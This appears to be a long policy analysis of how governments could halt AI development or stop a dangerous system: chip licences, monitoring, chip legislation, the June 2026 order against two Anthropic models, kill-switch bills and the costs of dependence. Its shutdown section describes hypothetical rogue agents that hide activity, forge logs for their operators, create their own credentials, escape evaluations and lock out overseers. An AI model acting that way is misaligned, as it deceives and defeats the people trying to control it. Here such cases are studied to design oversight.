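Once a government knows where the chips are, it needs a way to stop them. One proposal is to give each chip a licence that expires. The chip counts the time or the operations it has used and stops when its allowance runs out. To restart it, the owner enters a new code signed by the licensing authority. The owner can do this by hand, so the chip doesn't need a network connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes these *offline licences* in its design for a "Compute Pause Button".

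To begin a halt, the authority stops issuing codes. No order has to reach the chips, which avoids the kind of failure OpenAI had in September 2026. But the halt takes effect slowly if the licences are long. With 90-day licences that expire on different dates, half the chips would still be running after 45 days. A developer that had just renewed its licences could almost finish a 100-day training run.

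Shorter licences cause more accidental stops. If each renewal has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, a chip with 90-day licences will almost never stop by mistake, but a chip that needs permission every minute, as Nitzberg suggested, will do so about five times a year. Barnett and colleagues gave a low grade to all such controls that rely on features built into the chip.

To let companies keep using existing models during a halt, inspectors need to distinguish training from inference. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange updates to its weights, while in inference small groups of chips answer separate requests and exchange little data with other groups. Inspectors could look for this difference in network traffic and power use, or limit the connections between groups so that large training runs become impractical.

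Suppose the groups have to exchange one terabyte of updates after each of 100,000 training steps, over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. Each exchange takes more than two hours, so the exchanges alone would take about 25 years. If someone finds a way to train the model with an exchange only every 500 steps, the total falls to less than three weeks. According to Barnett, both large companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods for this *distributed training*. Reinforcement learning complicates monitoring further, because a model trained this way spends much of its training generating answers, as it would for customers.

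Barnett and colleagues gave a high grade to data-centre controls, including switches, limits on connections and outside measurements that identify what the chips are doing. The grade seems right for the switches but generous for the measurements. Barnett's later paper says that methods for distinguishing training from inference must still advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

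The crudest and most reliable method is to disconnect the chips from the electricity supply and have inspectors check that they stay disconnected. The inspectors don't have to understand the software or trust the chips' security. However, disconnection stops inference as well as training, so it is a last resort.

Cutting the power would also be fairly straightforward in an emergency if the dangerous system were confined to data centres. Barnett and colleagues do not know whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread to many personal computers. They suggest researching extreme measures, such as shutting down parts of the electrical grid, which would themselves do enormous harm.

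### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's plan for a halt relies on most of these mechanisms. Its ban on training above a compute threshold would still allow smaller runs and perhaps some larger ones for narrow, safe purposes. Monitoring would confirm that the chips in approved data centres ran only permitted work. His institute favours a halt, but he points out that governments wanting only to slow or steer AI would need nearly the same mechanisms. The mechanisms would be less useful to a government content to rely on liability law or companies' own safety reports.

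He identifies 15 developments that could make the plan much more costly or impossible, and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | People find ways to fool chip monitoring | Authorities lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training threshold | | Distributed training improves; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need much less compute, or models gain ability by running for longer |
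| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; enforcement is weak | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the United States and China go to war | |

The developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse mostly involve knowledge or copies. Governments can seize a chip, but they cannot make researchers forget a better training method. Most of the political failures are reversible in principle because people can change their minds.

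A reversible development can still have irreversible consequences, though. A state that refuses inspections can admit inspectors next year, but if it trains a catastrophically dangerous model in the meantime, admitting them will not undo that. Barnett's analysis allows for this, since he lists refusing inspections as a possible direct cause of such a model. He also expects AI companies to gain money, political power and better tools for persuasion, so his view that their influence is reversible seems optimistic.

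The ratings are judgements without probabilities or dates, but they still help in deciding what to do first. Tracking new chips is urgent because every untracked sale adds to a stock that authorities may never fully trace. Authorities can fix a weak monitoring method later if they still control the chips. Barnett also suggests that small customers should rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. This would keep the chips together but make those customers more dependent on the largest cloud companies.

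### A threshold that erodes

A ban on training above a certain amount of compute works only while dangerous models need that much. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with fewer operations. If a capability needs C operations today and efficiency improves g-fold each year, then after t years it needs

C ÷ g^t.

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates it at about six. The table shows what would happen to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today, assuming the chips stay the same.

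| Annual improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | less than one |

At the sixfold rate, a project that once needed a huge data centre would fit in a modest computer room after three years, and faster chips would make it even smaller. At the 60-fold rate, one chip could do the work in two weeks. This is close to the point where Barnett expects control of chips to fail altogether, when a single consumer graphics chip is enough.

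Regulators can leave a safety margin by setting the threshold at, say, a hundredth of the compute a dangerous model needs today. Such a model would then fall below the threshold in about four years at the threefold rate, two and a half at the sixfold rate, and just over one at the 60-fold rate. A lower threshold also catches more harmless models. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on broad tests with less compute than before. That would account for methods regulators know about but not ones a developer kept secret.

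On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A limit of 10^26 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from training them. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on those estimates could easily have set the threshold too high.

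Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a halt that took away many chips would probably also slow efficiency improvements. The rates in the table come from a period without a halt, so they may overstate how fast a threshold would erode during one.

Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research for a halt to last more than a few months. Inspectors might regularly interview leading researchers about their work. This could be feasible while relatively few people can advance the frontier, because a secret project would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. Interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

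Barnett and colleagues also consider stopping the production of AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories would have to close, and rivals could use satellite images and electricity data to check that they had. In 2025, forecasters expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so closing the factories would prevent a lot of growth. But it is hard to believe Barnett and colleagues' suggestion that this might delay dangerous AI by decades even if nobody controlled existing chips or research. If efficiency continues to improve sixfold a year, existing chips could do 216 times as much work after three years.

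### Attackers, smugglers and other suppliers

Nvidia objects to switches built into chips because attackers could use them too. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page for the bill of that name, acknowledges Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware". The worry is reasonable, because someone who found a flaw in a switch shared by millions of chips might be able to stop hospitals, banks and armies at once. Expiring licences have a similar weakness, since an attacker who blocked renewals would eventually stop the chips.

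How much damage an attacker could do depends on the mechanism. A device that only reports a chip's location cannot turn the chip off. If an attacker triggered a limit on connections between groups of chips, training would suffer but most inference would continue. Data centres already have main power switches, each of which affects one site. If governments knew where the chips were, they could therefore get much of the ability to stop large training runs without putting an off switch in every chip.

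Controls on chips often fail to prevent smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If those chips matched the H100 and were all connected, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a year. If training became six times more efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than two days.

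Smugglers can also buy chips directly from the manufacturer through front companies. CSIS recounts an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC this way. A registry would have listed those chips under a false customer, so factories also need to check who their buyers are. Authorities can enforce a halt without finding every chip, as long as they keep the number of hidden chips below what a dangerous training run would need. That threshold falls as training gets more efficient.

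Companies can also use chips abroad without moving them. Until recently, Chinese companies could get around export controls by renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that since November 19, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of processing power. Enforcing this rule requires information about customers as well as the chips' locations.

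Buyers who dislike American controls may turn to other suppliers. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China did not appear to weaken China's drive to make its own. If so, Nvidia would probably lose few long-term Chinese customers because of tracking devices. But China would make a growing number of its own chips, which would be outside American control.

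Barnett wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep the number of producers small. These controls could also make a joint halt harder to negotiate, because a halt would need the consent of China, the country they are meant to hold back. When American lawmakers moved to tighten the controls in July, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

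Whoever controls the chips could also abuse that power, for instance by cutting off a political opponent or protecting a favoured company. Barnett and colleagues admit that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but answer that controlling dangerous AI after it exists would require much more intrusive measures. This is a good answer for people who expect such AI, but gives others little reason to accept the controls.

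Private companies already have some of this power. Nvidia now makes cloud companies hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them, and can take chips back if a data centre is late. Public rules might at least let the cloud companies appeal. The design of the licences also affects who can stop the chips. If each licence needs signatures from two governments, either one can stop every chip by refusing to sign, whereas if one signature is enough, both must refuse.

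### What Congress may require

On December 4, 2026, three chip bills were close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include them, but Congress had not yet voted on the package. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

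The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking advanced chips after they are sold and sent abroad, through either location checks or inventories. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes his account more believable.

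The law could still be weak. The version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose periodic audits instead of electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text does not require inspections to be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and the department could address it in its detailed rules.

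The bill also says it does not require any mechanism that might impair a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes this as a prohibition, although the words it quotes would still let a manufacturer add a kill switch. The bill would help the government find chips abroad without giving it a new way to stop them. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where Barnett says most AI chips are. The government could start a register of domestic chips without any other country's agreement, since a small number of American companies own most of them.

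## Legal power to order a stop, and carrying it out

The US government has already taken two frontier AI models out of use without acting on the chips that run them. On June 12, 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter immediately required the company to have an export licence before letting any foreign national use them, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

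### The order of June 2026

Another American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. With it, users could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

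Lutnick reversed the order in two steps. On June 26, he allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. On June 30, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Restarting was quick because Anthropic still had the weights and servers, and its customers had had less than three weeks to move elsewhere.

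The shutdown went much further than the order, which did not bar Americans from using the models. Americans could have kept their access if Anthropic had already verified its users' nationality. A government's ability to stop an AI system precisely therefore depends partly on what the company has built beforehand. The order also locked Anthropic's foreign employees out of the models for two weeks, including some who may have been best able to repair the safeguards.

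The legal basis was shaky. Lutnick cited powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and to require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, but Mayer Brown could find no precedent for applying them to every foreigner. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had also declined to treat the use of software over the internet as an export. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

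The government did not publish the order, and news reports differ on why it was lifted. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Without that information, another developer can't tell what it would have to do to get a similar order lifted.

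### Who controls each switch

The June order took effect within a day because one company controlled both models and obeyed. Other incidents could involve many more organisations. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that people can interrupt an AI system at several levels, from the chips and buildings it runs on to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", an organisation that has the technical control to carry out a stop and may not be the developer.

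Each level allows both narrow and broad actions. A network company can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. A data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its developer may only have to block that person's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several organisations may have to act together. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive action that would stop it is, who can take it, how to reach them and how to check that it worked.

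*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), lists the possible responses in the order officials would use them. They would cut the electricity last because it is the least precise and costliest response.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
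| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
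| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre | Officials have to reach many companies, and may lack suitable legal powers |
| 6. Cut the grid power | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

They illustrate the ladder with a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed frontier model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent in a rented part of a data centre, so the developer has no control over it. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. Meanwhile it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

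Having many possible responses helps less than it seems if the AI system is working against them. If each of the first five steps independently failed 30% of the time, all five would fail in about 0.2% of incidents. But if the system deliberately undermined the response in one incident in 20, raising each step's failure rate to 80% in those incidents, all five would fail in about 1.9% of incidents overall, nearly eight times as many. Colgan and colleagues stress that a capable system could cause several failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people who might stop it.

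### Why cutting the power would be slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could both quickly and lawfully cut the power to a moderately dangerous AI system running on identifiable hardware. Their analysis excludes threats to civilisation, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis thought that cutting the power would be fairly straightforward if a dangerous system were confined to data centres, and they may be right about the engineering.

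Officials would first have to find the building. The agent would need only a few chips, so it could be in any of many smaller data centres. Cutting the grid connection might then achieve nothing for some time, because backup power can keep a data centre running, as it did in two recent events. Backup generators often have enough fuel for a day or more, and an agent breaking into hospital systems could do a lot of damage in that time.

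American electricity law mostly exists to keep the power on. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver electricity during an emergency such as a shortage. The secretary might be able to use a separate power to protect the grid from attack against an agent that had broken into electricity companies, but it would be much harder to apply to an agent that attacked only hospitals. States regulate most sales to customers and usually require notice before a disconnection unless there is an immediate physical hazard. An electricity company that received an unusual order might reasonably ask a court whether it had to obey.

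Colgan and colleagues therefore consider the courts the most realistic route if private companies won't act. A judge could order the data-centre operator to switch off particular servers, so backup power wouldn't keep them running. Getting the order need not take weeks, because American judges can already approve urgent search warrants by telephone. A law could also set out in advance what officials would have to show to get a shutdown order.

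Even a fast order would be useless against an agent that could move to other computers before the order was obtained. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge this, so their case for improving the process depends on some systems being dangerous enough to defeat their operators but unable to relocate easily. The agents in OpenAI's 2026 incidents suggest that such systems are realistic, although OpenAI could still stop those agents itself.

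### Comparing the legal powers

Most proposals for AI kill switches focus on who may order a stop. The table compares the June order with an existing power in European law and with one that U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | Export order of June 2026 | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Officials see an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get the technology | The European Commission considers action "necessary and appropriate" | A "covered incident" has occurred |
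| Who decides | Commerce secretary | European Commission | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| Scope | Two named models and all foreign nationals | General-purpose models on the EU market | AI systems developed with more than $100 million of compute, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from such systems |
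| Appeal | Lawsuit | EU courts | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| How it ends | The department withdraws it | No fixed end, but the Commission can close a case by accepting binding commitments | Not specified |

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine those that refuse. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission normally has to give a company at least ten working days to respond first, though it can act sooner in urgent cases. This procedure suits a model with a persistent defect better than an attack in progress. The power also applies only within the EU, so a closed model withdrawn there could keep running in the United States.

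The American bill would create a faster process. The secretary could order a company to stop inference, cut off users or shut down a system, in proportion to the incident. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and tell users how the order affected them. The department would then verify compliance. Preserving the weights is sensible because it lets investigators examine the model and keeps a mistaken shutdown reversible.

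*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. Unintended conduct qualifies as an incident if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding from a monitor also qualifies, even if nobody gets hurt. If testers found that a model could help build a biological weapon, but the model had so far behaved exactly as its developer intended, the secretary could not use this power.

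The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense when researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could answer that the test stopped being structured once the agents escaped. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill after that attack, so it would be odd to leave this uncertain. The EU AI Act has a similar gap, since it generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market.

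In the Brown scenario, the bill would probably not cover the companies that could stop the agent. An order could go to the developer, but the developer has no control over the agent. The mid-sized firm running it would be exempt if it earned less than $500 million a year from such systems, and the bill gives the secretary no emergency power over a data centre that only rents out space. A developer that publishes weights without offering a hosted service also seems to fall outside the bill.

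The penalty for disobeying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day. That would be ruinous for a company at the bill's revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI systems. But a company that earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, might prefer to pay. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take longer.

The bill has no rule for when an order ends. A company can petition the secretary only within the first 48 hours, so if it repairs the system in the third week, it has no right to a new decision. An automatic expiry date would solve this. For example, an order could lapse after 14 days unless the secretary gave new reasons for renewing it.

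Hall reported that the bill was still in committee in mid-September. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, Senate bill S. 5417 and an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18. Newsom issued the order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Outside a declared emergency, such an order directs state agencies and cannot by itself make a private company install a kill switch. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month.

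### False alarms and misuse

A government with the power to stop AI systems quickly can also use it on a harmless one. In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use this power, what they would shut off and when doing so would be justified. Officials may also feel pressure to overreact. The article cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

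The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how long the shutdown lasts. Suppose a shutdown does 1 unit of harm a day, prevents 100 units if the alarm is genuine, and lasts until investigators find out whether it is. If they need seven days, an order is worthwhile when the chance of a genuine alarm is above 7%. If they need 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, the chance has to be above 18%. A quick and honest review therefore lets officials act on weaker evidence. The kill-switch bill allows a week at most for a company's petition and the secretary's answer, but the petition automatically fails if the secretary doesn't answer, so officials could meet the deadline without reviewing anything.

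It is still hard to say whether the June order was a false alarm. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weaknesses, withdrawing two models did little for security. If officials had evidence that these two were unusually dangerous, the order may have prevented serious attacks. Once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, officials could have published a summary of any such evidence without helping attackers much.

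A government could also deliberately misuse its power to order a stop. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February after a contract dispute. The suspicion does not prove that the June order was retaliation, but retaliation is hard to rule out when a government gives no reasons. A company that expects unfair treatment also has less reason to report its own problems.

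*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, Washington Examiner, 2026) accuses the bill's supporters of taking policy from science fiction. The article describes an imaginary AI that disables air traffic control and locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. OpenAI's agents had by then actually done something less dramatic, so the problem is not purely fictional. The scenario is still a useful warning about design, because a shutdown command that depends on the AI's own servers would fail just when people needed it.

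### Preparing now and regulating later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests that governments prepare for dangerous AI without yet deciding how to regulate it. It recommends that they avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost unlimited money on becoming able to regulate well. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict its dangers well, that it will need some government oversight, and that building a competent regulator takes years.

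Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would give the government better information. Developers would report safety tests and security measures to a federal agency, and independent auditors would check whether companies followed their own policies. Employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if their employer had broken no law. The burden could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

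Governments would also hire more experts than they currently need, perhaps including a reserve of private specialists they could call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart. Better security for model weights belongs in the plan too, because a government cannot delay the release of a model that a foreign power has already stolen.

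These measures would help officials notice and understand a danger, but would not let them order a stop. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. They see the government's dispute with Anthropic as an example, since it involved the kind of swift action people might want in a real emergency. Their caution is understandable, but the June order shows that a government without a suitable power may stretch an unsuitable one. A narrow power that required published reasons, court review and an expiry date could be safer than leaving officials to improvise.

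Their main protection against abuse is oversight by elected politicians, including the White House. That doesn't help if the White House is responsible for the abuse. A reader's comment on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, adds that the Supreme Court ruled on June 29 that the Federal Trade Commission is no longer politically independent. Experts whom a president can replace may be less willing to report that an alarm was false.

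Another reader pointed out that deciding when to use a government's new powers may be harder than creating them. Suppose a danger doubles every two months. A government that recognises it at a level of 10 and needs six months to pass a law will act when the danger has reached 80. A prepared government that also recognises it at 10 but needs only one month will act at 14. But if the prepared government doesn't recognise the danger until it reaches 40, it will act at 57 and lose most of the advantage of being prepared.

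Winter and Bullock note that institutions react late to rapid growth, citing the experts who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 and the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off. They use this to argue for preparing early, but it is also a reason to doubt that officials will know when to stop preparing and act. Some options, such as keeping a dangerous model's weights private, may be lost before they do.

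One partial solution is to pass conditional rules in advance, which Winter and Bullock mention as a way to make rules flexible. For example, a law could forbid publishing the weights of any model that passes a specified test of bioweapons skills, and would have no effect until a model did. Officials would then not have to agree during a crisis that it was time to act, though they would still need reliable tests, and developers might try to make their models fail them.

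Triggers also go out of date. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Lieu and Moran's bill uses the same $100 million figure, but requires the homeland security secretary to update the definition within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

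## Dependence on AI and the rising cost of stopping

A government may have the legal power to stop an AI system and a switch that works, but not use them because too many people have come to need the system. In the running example, once the cost of reversing (k) passes 60, rolling back a harmful system is no longer worthwhile, even though the switch still works. Well before that point, a higher k increases hysteresis, so whoever holds the option to stop needs stronger evidence of harm before using it.

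### Work rebuilt around AI

Companies save money with AI partly by reorganising their work, and undoing that is harder than cancelling a software subscription. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) lists several measured gains, including one from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average.

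Suppose a call centre with 100 agents makes the same gain. It could then answer its usual calls with 87 agents. If it dismisses the other 13 and then loses the AI, it can answer only 87% of those calls until it has hired and trained replacements. If it had kept all 100 and answered more calls, losing the AI would only return it to its original call volume. Novice agents in that study gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little, so a company that had replaced its veterans with cheaper novices would lose more of its capacity.

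According to surveys cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), businesses are adopting AI quickly but unevenly, with large differences by company size, sector and type of work. Adoption figures are a poor guide to dependence because they count a company that drafts emails with AI, and could stop tomorrow, the same as one that has replaced its call centre with AI. A more useful measure would be how much of its work a company could still do a week after losing AI.

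### Lost skill

If people lose skills while AI does part of their work, stopping using it lowers their performance by more than the AI raised it. Suppose doctors find precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies unaided and in 32% with AI. Switching the AI off lowers the detection rate by 4 percentage points if the doctors have kept their skills, but by 10 if their unaided rate has since fallen to 22%.

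In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found growths less often on their own after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. But the study was not randomised, so a change in patients or season might explain some of the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

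*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
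| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was about the same as their first. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian study's margin of error for experienced doctors would allow a fall to about 23%. AI also had not improved those doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it.

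Experiments outside medicine also disagree. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems to solve. Some people had a chatbot, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. In the better controlled of the two fraction experiments, people who had used the chatbot solved 71% of those last problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. Those who had mostly asked it for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use it, so the gap between answers and hints may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show that anyone had permanently lost a skill.

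Cruces and colleagues found no loss among 1,174 adults in Argentina who worked on a business problem with or without AI and then answered questions alone. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI did slightly better. However, the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the result suggests that participants understood that problem but doesn't show that they could have solved a new one unaided.

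The evidence so far suggests that relying on AI can erode people's skills, but that they can avoid this if they still do some of the thinking. Managers may not notice the loss while the AI is running. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did alone.

### Attachment to a model

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. The company had no technical trouble withdrawing the model, but users protested, and within days it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

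*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts made over nine days with the protesters' hashtag, #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so the percentages describe the protesters rather than ChatGPT users in general.

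OpenAI tried again in 2026, retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 after about two weeks' notice. By then it had given users ways to make newer models warmer, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though 0.1% of 500 million users would still be half a million people. Users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, but this time the company went ahead. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts about the two withdrawals and concluded that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for its users.

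*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Such a model would not have to resist shutdown itself. The GPT-4o case is only weak evidence for this, since OpenAI had removed the model as part of a product launch and could easily restore it. OpenAI might have refused to do so if it had believed the model was dangerous.

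### Money and political influence

Investors, employees and suppliers stand to lose if AI development stops, and some of them can afford to campaign against stopping it. Before the November 2026 US elections, AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of this went to *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

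*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival donor networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

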